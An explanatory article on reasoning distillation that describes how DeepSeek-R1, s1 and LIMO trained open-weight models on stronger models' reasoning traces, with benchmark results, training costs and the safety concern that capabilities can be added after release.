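# Adding reasoning to released open models by training them on stronger models' reasoning traces

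## Reasoning traces and how one model learns from another's

Reasoning distillation trains one language model on the worked solutions of another. The stronger model, the teacher, solves problems in mathematics, code or science and writes out its working at length. The weaker model, the student, trains on that text until it produces similar working. From late 2024, researchers began applying the method to models that anyone could already download, and scores on hard mathematics and science tests rose sharply, sometimes after training on only a thousand examples. Applying reasoning distillation to a model that has already been released is a retrofit. Retrofits matter for safety as well as performance, because a developer who decides that a model is safe to publish is judging it as it is at release, and other people can keep improving it afterwards.

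### What a developer releases

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers (usually billions of them) that training adjusts. Most of the training is pretraining, in which the model trains on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting model is good at continuing text, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, because people also write lists of questions. Developers fix this with instruction tuning, which trains the model further on requests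 paired with suitable responses. They often train it to decline harmful requests as well.

The released base of a retrofit, meaning the public model it starts from, may be only pretrained or already instruction-tuned, since developers publish both kinds. The difference matters when interpreting a reported gain. A model that does not yet answer questions properly starts with a low score, and part of any rise may come from learning to answer at all.

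A company that keeps its model closed runs it on its own servers, so it can add a filter, change the model or switch it off. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model and train it further. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copy, which hinders casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall the copies on other people's machines or make their owners install a corrected version. The same kind of fine-tuning that adds abilities can also remove the developer's safeguards. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists pre-release tests for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm.

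The release margin is the gap a developer leaves between a model's assessed capability at release and the level the developer judges dangerous. It has to be large enough to cover any capability that other people can later add to the model, including by training it on a stronger model's reasoning traces.

### What a reasoning trace looks like

A reasoning trace is the long text, with its checks and changes of approach, that a model writes before its final answer. Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or by 5 but not by both. An invented trace, much shorter than a real one, might run:

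> There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, which makes 70. The multiples of 10 are in both lists, so I subtract 10 and get 60. Wait, the condition is "not both", so the multiples of 10 should not count at all, and 60 still includes each of them once. Subtracting another 10 gives 50. Let me check on a small range. From 1 to 10 the numbers are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. That is five, and the pattern repeats every ten numbers, so 5 × 10 = 50. The answer is 50.

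A conventional solution would leave out the 60, but the trace keeps the mistake, the point where it is noticed, and a check of the new result by another method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of the same name, includes a real trace in which the model starts squaring an equation, writes "Wait, wait", and begins the derivation again. Real traces can be very long. One training run in that paper had a limit of 32,768 tokens per attempt, which DeepSeek later doubled.

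### Learning from the teacher's text

The usual way to train on traces is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to predict given example texts token by token. For each example, the training program computes a loss, a number that measures how improbable the student finds the teacher's text:

loss = − Σ log p(next token | question, text so far)

The sum runs over all the tokens of the trace and the answer. The question supplies context but adds nothing to the loss.

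In the invented trace, the teacher's next three tokens after "That gives 60." are "Wait", a comma, and "the". If the student gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.9 and 0.3, the three terms of the loss, using natural logarithms, are 3.91, 0.11 and 1.20, which add up to 5.22. Three quarters of the loss comes from "Wait", because the student was about to stop at 60. Training shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss. If, after many such examples, the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.4 at this point, that term falls to 0.92 and the total to 2.23.

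The formula has no term for whether the answer is right. The loss is computed the same way for a trace that ends in a wrong number as for a correct one, so researchers who want correct examples have to filter them beforehand. Longer parts of an example also contribute more terms to the loss. In an example with 5,000 tokens of trace and 10 of answer, nearly all the terms come from the trace.

It may not be obvious that this copying exercise deserves the name distillation, which originally meant transferring a teacher's whole distribution of outputs. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, set out the connection. Start from the ideal goal, a student that gives every possible response y to a question x the same probability as the teacher does. The standard measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

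Σ p_teacher(y | x) · [log p_teacher(y | x) − log p_student(y | x)]

The first logarithm does not depend on the student, so training can ignore it. That leaves an average of −log p_student(y | x), weighted by how likely the teacher is to give each response. Researchers can't sum over all possible responses, so they estimate the average by sampling one from the teacher. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so its negative logarithm is a sum over tokens, which is the SFT loss. The idea goes back to *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), a machine translation paper that trained the student on something close to the teacher's most probable output. Work on reasoning mostly uses random samples.

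One or a few samples show only a small part of what the teacher might have written. Yan and colleagues also stress a mismatch they call exposure bias. In training, the student always continues from the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue from its own, including any mistakes, which can compound.

### Training with more than text

Another form of distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. After "That gives 60.", the teacher might put 0.6 on "Wait", 0.3 on "But" and the rest elsewhere. The written trace shows only "Wait", but a student trained on the full set of probabilities also learns that "But" was a likely continuation, so it learns more from each token. However, this method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and matching them is difficult if the two models split text into tokens differently. SFT on text avoids both problems,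 so a student can learn from any teacher whose traces someone can save.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities are used to score each token. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) contrasts this with reinforcement learning (RL), which scores a model's own attempts and makes the better ones more likely. In RL, the score usually comes only after the response is complete. RL also needs no teacher. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, DeepSeek took a pretrained model, sampled 16 attempts at each question, rewarded correct final answers and proper formatting, and compared each attempt's reward with its group's average. The share of problems the model solved in a single attempt on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

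If all 16 attempts at a question earn the same reward, none differs from the group average, so the question provides no training signal. A small model will often fail every attempt at a hard problem and so learn nothing from it. A teacher's trace supplies a successful attempt that the student could not have found alone.

### The tests, and what one question is worth

Papers on retrofits repeatedly use four tests. One is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a three-hour, 15-question exam that the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) sets for students who did exceptionally well in earlier rounds. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so marking by computer is trivial. AI researchers commonly combine each year's two versions into a 30-problem test.

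MATH-500 is a set of test problems left over from OpenAI's work on *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). The researchers wanted more training problems, so they moved 4,500 from the test portion of MATH, an existing collection of competition mathematics, into their training set. They kept the remaining 500, chosen uniformly at random, for evaluation. The strongest models now score so close to the maximum that several recent reports on frontier models omit MATH-500, as *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes.

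GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that domain experts scored 65%, while skilled non-experts scored 34% despite spending more than half an hour on average with unrestricted web access. Guessing would score 25%. GPQA Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Because the questions were selected this way, the human scores on the full set do not apply to Diamond. When Vals AI ran Diamond (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o of November 2024 scored 53.8% and its early reasoning model o1 scored 73.2%. By September 2026 the top score was 95.5%, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models.

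*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects programming problems from contest websites and records the date of each contest. A program counts as correct only if it passes all of a problem's hidden tests, about 17 on average. The dates make it possible to test a model only on problems published after its training data ends, which guards against contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data. One DeepSeek model did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023 than on earlier ones, probably because it had trained on the earlier ones. A LiveCodeBench score therefore means little without the date range of its problems. For a distilled student, the problems should also be newer than the teacher's training data, since the student may learn solutions from that data through the teacher.

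| Test | Problems | One problem is worth |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, one paper | 15 | 6.7 points |
| AIME, both papers of a year | 30 | 3.3 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.5 points |
| LiveCodeBench, September 2023 to May 2024 | 349 | 0.3 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 points |

The usual measure is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts, and it can be much higher. If a model has a 25% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its expected pass@1 on that problem is 25% and its expected pass@8 is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%.

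Models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same model's score varies from run to run. If a model had an even chance of solving each of 30 problems, its scores would average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) measured this variation for nine models over 20 runs each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on small tests. AIME has 30 problems, so a 3-point lead in one run is a difference of one problem, which is too little to show that one model is better. Averaging many runs removes much of this noise, but not the uncertainty from testing on only 30 problems.

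### The case against imitation in 2023

Earlier work gave good reason to expect little from retrofits. In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported near parity with it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim by training GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but the models did not improve on their base models in benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, and some scores fell.

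On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score dropped from 20 to 15 after training on broad ChatGPT conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31. The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without this training did so 13% of the time and the student with the most data did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% agreement between two samples from ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining, that modest fine-tuning only helps draw them out, and that open developers would do better to build stronger base models. If that held generally, a developer could publish weights with a fairly thin release margin, at least with respect to low-cost imitation.

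Another result in the same paper points the other way. When the researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 synthetic examples resembling Natural Questions, its score rose to 27, most of the way to ChatGPT's. So narrow imitation worked even on a weak base model. The broad data was also ordinary chat, which contained confident answers but little of the reasoning behind them. The researchers cut it into blocks of 2,048 tokens, too short for many of the traces that reasoning models later produced. And if fine-tuning does mainly draw out what a model learned in pretraining, it might draw out much more from a base model pretrained on far more mathematics.

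Efforts to add reasoning to released open models began in late 2024 and tested whether training on long reasoning traces has different effects from training on chat answers. The first large comparison came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released six open models fine-tuned on R1's output.

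## DeepSeek-R1's six distilled models

Two months before DeepSeek's release, a group based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had already trained an open model on solutions written by a closed one. In the second part of *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) started from Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a pretrained mathematics model that Alibaba had published in September 2024. OpenAI hides o1's internal reasoning, so they prompted o1 to write out its working and collected tens of thousands of these long solutions. They then ran two rounds of SFT. The first used ordinary solutions to olympiad-level problems, which a small OpenAI model had rewritten to be longer and more detailed, and the second used the solutions from o1.

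The student solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, the early version of o1, solved 12, and the smaller o1-mini solved 21. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* that Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the same base solved 9, about four fewer than the student. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned a general Qwen model on 10,750 of these mathematical examples, half of them translated into Chinese. Its score on a set of general questions rose from 77.2 to 87.2, but its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, stayed between 10 and 11. They warned that a distilled model cannot surpass its teacher, and cited OpenAI's terms of use as a reason not to publish their full procedure.

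DeepSeek owned its teacher, so it could save complete traces, and it used far more of them.

### How DeepSeek made the 800,000 examples

DeepSeek describes the training set for the six distilled models in the supplement to the *Nature* version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. It fine-tuned its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on a few thousand readable traces, ran RL, fine-tuned on a much larger set of examples, and ran RL again. It later trained the six distilled models on that same larger set. The reasoning traces in the set came from an intermediate version of R1 that had been through only the first round of RL.

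For the reasoning part, DeepSeek gathered problems with known answers, sampled several responses to each, and kept only the correct ones, a procedure called rejection sampling. Simple rules could check many of the answers, for instance by matching a number or running a program against tests. For the rest, the company's general chat model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each response with a reference answer. DeepSeek also dropped traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because they were hard to read. About 600,000 examples remained.

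About 200,000 more examples cover tasks such as writing, translation, factual questions and questions about the model itself. DeepSeek took some of these from the data it had used to tune V3. For some tasks it prompted V3 to write out its reasoning before answering, but not for simple messages such as "hello".

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
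| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

The whole set contains about 4.3 billion tokens. General tasks make up 22% of the examples but only 6% of the tokens, so the students trained overwhelmingly on mathematics and code. Science makes up about 1%, so practice on science questions is unlikely to be the main cause of a rise in GPQA Diamond scores.

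DeepSeek trained each student using only SFT, for two to three epochs (complete passes) over the set, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per example. It expected that adding RL could raise the scores substantially, but left that to other researchers. The scores below are therefore a low estimate of what the same starting models could achieve, and later students trained on more traces did score higher.

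### The six released bases

DeepSeek pretrained none of the six bases. Four came from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family.

| Student | Released base | State of the base | Base published |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | pretrained only | September 2024 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | pretrained only | September 2024 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | pretrained only | September 2024 |
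| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | pretrained only | September 2024 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | pretrained only | July 2024 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | December 2024 |

The number at the end of each student's name is its size in billions of parameters. Meta described the family that includes Llama-3.1-8B in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), about six months before DeepSeek published its students. Meta released the largest base model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, only about six weeks before the students, on 6 December 2024, according to its model card on Hugging Face.

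### Scores before and after

The measured gain from distillation depends heavily on which model is used as the baseline. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 55.4% on the MATH test as a pretrained model, with worked examples in the prompt, and 83.6% after Alibaba's own instruction tuning. The R1 student built on the pretrained model scores 92.8% on MATH-500, which is 37 points higher than the pretrained model but only 9 points higher than the instruction-tuned one.

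The table uses the instruction-tuned versions because they show what each developer had already achieved with the same base model. The earlier Qwen scores come from Yang and colleagues and from the Qwen team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). The earlier Llama scores are Meta's, as reproduced on Microsoft's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* page, except for the LiveCodeBench figure, which the Qwen team reported. All later scores come from DeepSeek's supplement. A dash means these sources give no earlier score.

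| Base | AIME 2024 | MATH, then MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 10.0 → 28.9 | 75.8 → 83.9 | – → 33.8 | – → 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.7 → 55.5 | 83.6 → 92.8 | – → 49.1 | – → 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | – → 69.7 | 80.0 → 93.9 | 45.5 → 59.1 | 42.6 → 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | – → 72.6 | 83.1 → 94.3 | 49.5 → 62.1 | 51.2 → 57.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – → 50.4 | 51.9 → 89.1 | 31.8 → 49.0 | 8.3 → 39.6 |
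| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | – → 70.0 | 77.0 → 94.5 | 50.5 → 65.2 | – → 57.5 |

The score rises in all 15 pairs, which supports the claim in *DeepSeek-R1* that the distilled models surpass the instruction-tuned versions of their base models. The sizes of the gains are less certain because the earlier and later tests differed.

On AIME, Yang and colleagues gave each model one attempt per problem and had it always choose the most probable token, while DeepSeek averaged results over 64 randomly sampled attempts. Run-to-run noise can't plausibly explain a rise from 5 problems to an average of nearly 17. DeepSeek also allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer, while Alibaba built its general Qwen2.5 models to write at most about 8,000 tokens. Some of the gain therefore comes from longer answers, which take more compute to produce.

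The earlier MATH scores are for the original test, and the later ones are for MATH-500, a random sample of 500 of its problems. This change should shift a score by only a couple of points. Different laboratories' scores for the same model can differ by more. Meta reports 51.9% for its instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, while Yang and colleagues measured 47.2%. A 4.7-point discrepancy would considerably shrink the smallest MATH gain in the table, which is 8 points, but would not reverse it.

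DeepSeek tested on GPQA's Diamond subset, but the Qwen team does not say whether its GPQA scores are for that subset. The Llama scores are for Diamond both before and after distillation, and they rise by 17 and 15 points.

LiveCodeBench scores are the least comparable of the four. The Qwen team used problems from May 2023 to September 2024, and DeepSeek used problems from August 2024 to January 2025. The later problems look harder. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 40.7% on the Qwen team's range, while the larger GPT-4o scored 32.9% on DeepSeek's. So the 6-point gain for Qwen2.5-32B probably understates its improvement.

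DeepSeek also tried to keep test problems out of the training data. It took its mathematical fine-tuning problems only from competitions held before 2023, and it removed text that shared a sequence of ten tokens with a test question or solution. DeepSeek acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrases, so contamination is a bigger concern for the older MATH problems than for AIME 2024. The teacher, R1, at least did nearly as well on new problems, solving 75% of AIME 2025, which took place after its training, compared with 79.8% of AIME 2024.

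DeepSeek tested some closed models under its own conditions, which makes the comparison cleaner. The 32B student beat o1-mini on all four tests, with 72.6% against 63.6% on AIME and 57.2% against 53.8% on LiveCodeBench. OpenAI had released o1-mini in the same month that Alibaba published the student's base model. DeepSeek also promoted its smallest student, the 1.5B model, for beating GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AIME and MATH-500. But that model scored only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing earns 25%, and its 16.9% on LiveCodeBench was about half of GPT-4o's score.

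### Llama and Qwen, small and large

Before distillation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was much better at mathematics than Llama-3.1-8B. Alibaba had trained it on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text, and in Yang and colleagues' tests of the pretrained models it scored 55.4% on MATH, while Llama scored 20.3%. After both were distilled on 800,000 examples, the Qwen student led by less than 4 points on MATH-500 and by 5 points on AIME. The two were level on GPQA Diamond, and the Llama student led by 2 points on LiveCodeBench. Llama-3.1-8B's low MATH score at release was therefore a poor guide to how much other developers could improve it.

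The largest student, a Llama model, has more than twice as many parameters as the second largest, the 32B Qwen student, but their scores are within 3 points of each other on AIME, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench. The Llama student leads by 3 points on GPQA Diamond, perhaps because a larger model stores more scientific knowledge. Size is not the only difference between them, because the Llama student also started from an instruction-tuned model and DeepSeek trained it with a lower learning rate.

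Within the Qwen family, larger students scored higher on every test, but the gains shrank as size increased. AIME scores rose by 27 points from 1.5B to 7B, 14 from 7B to 14B, and 3 from 14B to 32B. The 1.5B and 7B students were trained from mathematics-specialist bases and the larger two from general models, which probably gave the smaller students higher AIME scores than general bases of the same size would have.

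The gaps narrowed further when DeepSeek had each student attempt every AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer. The 7B student's score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, the same as the 32B student's under this method, and the 70B student matched R1 at 86.7%. Voting works well on AIME because identical whole-number answers are easy to count, but it would help much less with an essay or a long program.

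### Distillation against direct reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a teacher was needed. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the pretrained base of its 32B student, directly by RL on mathematics, code and science problems. The run lasted more than 10,000 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question. DeepSeek then compared the resulting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, with the distilled student and with QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's experimental reasoning model.

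| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, vote of 64 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero (direct RL) | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 60.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 | 41.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scored higher than the RL-trained one by 26 points on AIME, 17 on LiveCodeBench, 7 on GPQA Diamond and 3 on MATH-500. Since both models started from the same weights and took the same tests, this comparison is stronger evidence than the before-and-after table. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the economical way to improve a small model, and that RL on a small model takes enormous computing power and may still not match distillation. It added that going beyond the best existing systems may still require stronger base models and larger RL runs.

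DeepSeek did not equalize computing power between the direct RL and distillation runs, and the supplement's cost table covers neither. A rough count from the published settings gives at least 5.1 million attempts for the RL run (10,000 steps of 512). The distilled student trained on 800,000 examples two or three times each, for a total of 1.6 to 2.4 million, at an average of 5,355 tokens. If the RL attempts averaged even half that length, the RL run trained on more tokens than the distillation run. The RL model also had to generate every attempt one token at a time, which takes much more computation than training on finished text. Direct RL's worse result was therefore probably not due to less computing power being spent on the student.

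Including the teacher's training reverses the comparison. DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than a thousand times as many as it used to fine-tune the student. Turning that base into R1-Zero and R1 took a further 147,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $294,000, including 5,000 hours, or $10,000, to create the fine-tuning data. Distillation is therefore cheap for someone who doesn't have to pay for the teacher's training. Anyone who wanted to retrofit an open model after January 2025 could avoid that expense because DeepSeek had published R1's weights too.

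The conclusion is weaker as a claim about the limits of RL, because it rests on one run with one set of settings. DeepSeek had mixed results with RL on smaller models. Its early runs on a 7B model and a 16B model did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, and the models became repetitive as their answers grew longer. But after a later run, a different 7B model, Qwen2-Math-7B, solved 22.3% of AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version.

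### What the bases had already seen

A student might improve quickly because its pretraining data already contained similar reasoning, which fine-tuning only had to bring out. There is some reason to suspect this. DeepSeek found that web pages in V3-Base's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which it had not added deliberately. The same pages could easily have ended up in other companies' data. Alibaba deliberately used two earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models to write synthetic mathematics, code and general-knowledge data for pretraining, according to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*. For the mathematics models, Yang and colleagues added many problems and solutions written by Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct.

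DeepSeek ran the Qwen2-Math-7B experiment to address this concern. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, a month before o1 appeared, so Alibaba could not have trained it on output from o1 or its successors. The improvement shows that RL can produce longer reasoning without such exposure. However, DeepSeek did not distill R1 into this base model, so the experiment does not show whether the six distilled models depended on earlier exposure.

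The Llama students are a better test because their pretraining data can't include o1-style traces. Meta published Llama-3.1-8B in July 2024, also before o1, and the pretraining data for Llama-3.3-70B stops in December 2023. Both models still improved greatly, and Llama-3.1-8B has the largest gain in the table on each of MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench. A retrofit therefore doesn't need a base model already trained on a reasoning model's output. Both bases were surely trained on many ordinary worked solutions, some of them written by earlier chat models, and the experiment can't rule out that this mattered. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5-Math models on far more such solutions, but in passages of at most 4,096 tokens, shorter than the average mathematical example in DeepSeek's set.

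These results make it hard to generalize Gudibande and colleagues' 2023 finding that broad imitation transfers style but little ability. But DeepSeek's approach differed from the 2023 study's in several ways. DeepSeek used full reasoning traces and stronger base models, checked the answers to the reasoning problems, and had a training set with nearly 30 times as many tokens as the study's largest. DeepSeek did not report training a student on a smaller sample of its data, so its results can't show how many of the 800,000 examples were necessary.

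## s1 and LIMO: about a thousand traces

Within three weeks of R1's release, two research groups got much of the same gain from about a thousand traces. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the model DeepSeek had trained to make its 32B student. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained it on 1,000 examples. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 at first and 800 in a later version.

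### How s1 chose its questions

The s1 team collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Most were competition mathematics, but the team also wrote up problems from Stanford's doctoral exams in statistics and brain-teasers like those trading firms use in interviews. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, a reasoning model whose working users could see at the time, wrote a trace and an answer for each question.

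The team then cut the pool in three steps. For quality, it removed failed responses and badly formatted examples, such as questions that refer to a missing image, leaving 51,581. For difficulty, it had two Qwen2.5 models, a 7B model and the 32B base itself, attempt every question. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the answers, and the team dropped every question that either model got right, leaving 24,496. For diversity, Claude sorted the questions by subject. A program then repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew one question from it, favouring questions with longer traces. The final set, called s1K, has 1,000 questions from 50 subjects.

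None of these steps required Gemini's answer to be correct. Claude graded only 53.6% of the answers in s1K as correct, whereas DeepSeek had kept only correct solutions to its reasoning problems. Later experiments on what a student model learns from a trace tested how much correctness matters.

To find out whether the selection helped, Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same base on four other sets and compared the scores.

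| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Random choice | 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| Diverse subjects, any difficulty | 1,000 | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| Longest traces | 1,000 | 33.3 | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| Full pool | 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

On AIME, models trained on the three alternative sets of 1,000 examples scored 13 to 23 points below the model trained on s1K, or 4 to 7 of the 30 problems. The team resampled the test problems to estimate the uncertainty, and the 95% range for the shortfall was 3 to 27 points for the random set and 0 to 37 points for the longest traces. The selection probably did help on AIME, but 30 problems are too few to show by how much.

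Careful selection mattered less on MATH-500, which consists of ordinary competition problems. The base model scored 84.0% before training on the traces. Training on s1K added 9 points, and training on a thousand randomly chosen traces added 6.6.

The two students differed by exactly one problem on each of the three tests, so the full pool had no detectable advantage over s1K. The AIME range is again wide, from 13 points worse to 20 points better. The other 58,000 examples also included faulty ones and questions the base model could already answer, so the comparison doesn't show how much another 58,000 hard questions with better traces would have added.

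### What the training cost

Training on s1K took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips for AI. That is about 7 chip-hours, compared with 394 for the full pool. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek used to price R1, the s1K run would cost about $14. Gizmodo reported less than $50 in cloud credits. DeepSeek spent about 21,000 times as many chip-hours turning its pretrained model into R1-Zero and R1.

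The $14 covers only the final training run. It excludes the cost of generating Gemini's 59,000 traces, running two Qwen models on every question, grading those attempts, and any trial runs. But the team published s1K, so anyone repeating the training only has to pay for the final run.

Another group's training cost was higher but still small. *Beyond Scaling Law* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese companies ZTE and China Mobile, reports that training a 32B model on 1,000 examples took about 9 hours on eight H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. That is 72 chip-hours, or $144 at the same rate. The training used ten passes over the data, compared with five for s1.

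### Budget forcing

Muennighoff and colleagues also changed how the finished model runs. The model normally writes its trace, then a marker that ends the thinking, then its answer. Their method, budget forcing, controls how long the thinking lasts by editing the text as the model generates it, without changing the weights.

To shorten the thinking, the program that runs the model inserts the end marker when the trace reaches a set number of tokens, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far. To lengthen the thinking, the program blocks the end marker when the model is about to produce it and adds the word "Wait" to the trace instead. The model then continues, often by checking what it has just written. The program can do this several times. In the paper's example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry", then checks the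 word again after the added "Wait" and corrects its answer to three.

| | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 without budget forcing | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

On AIME 2024, training on s1K raised the score from 8 of 30 problems (27%) to 15 (50%), and budget forcing, which added "Wait" up to four times, raised it to 17 (57%). Training therefore accounts for 23 of the 30 percentage points gained, and budget forcing for the other 7. The base model's true score is probably lower than 27%, since that figure comes from a single run and averages over several runs were lower. Ye and colleagues measured 16.5% for the same model over four attempts per problem, and Wu and colleagues measured 17.5% over 16. With those baselines, the gain from training is about 33 points.

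Two extra problems are well within the noise of a single run, and later work gives little reason to expect more from adding "Wait". *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examined s1's claim that accuracy rises steadily as the model gets more tokens to think with. All the models it tested showed such a rise, including models never trained on long traces, because a tight limit cuts off solutions that would otherwise have been correct. Lengthening the thinking with "Wait" gave inconsistent results, and the models often repeated earlier reasoning and answers.

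*Budget Internalization* (2026) tried budget forcing on a recent small model trained with RL under a fixed token budget. With up to four added "Wait"s and a limit of 64,000 tokens, the model wrote about 2,600 more tokens per AIME answer, but its accuracy had already levelled off by 16,000 tokens. Budget forcing needs no training, so anyone running an open-weight model can apply it, but most of s1's gain came from the thousand traces.

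### New traces for the same questions

R1 appeared just before s1, and the team soon replaced Gemini's traces with R1's for the same 1,000 questions. The *s1-32B* model card, on Hugging Face under the project name simplescaling, compares the original student with the new one, s1.1. Both sets of scores include budget forcing.

| Test | s1, Gemini's traces | s1.1, R1's traces | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
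| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 17 → 17 of 30 |
| AIME 2025, part I | 26.7 | 60.0 | 4 → 9 of 15 |
| MATH-500 | 93.0 | 95.4 | 465 → 477 of 500 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.6 | 63.6 | 118 → 126 of 198 |

The 33-point rise on AIME 2025 is a difference of five problems out of 15. If the two students were equally good and gave different results on exactly five problems, each of those would be equally likely to favour either student, and all five would favour the same one one time in 16. If they differed on more than five problems, a net lead of five would be even more likely by chance. The AIME result therefore suggests that R1's traces were better, but is far from proving it. The small gains on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond also favour R1's traces.

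The unchanged AIME 2024 score is hard to interpret. Those problems were public for months before Alibaba released the base model, so some may have been in its training data, which would help both students. The 2025 exam took place after s1 was released, so it is the cleaner test.

Wu and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the s1K questions with new traces. To get a steadier measurement, they averaged 16 runs over all 30 problems from each year's AIME. The model trained on R1's traces scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 46.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 17.5% and 10% for the base model. The thousand examples therefore produced a large gain on new problems, although the 2025 score is well below the 60% that s1.1 reached on part I of that year's exam.

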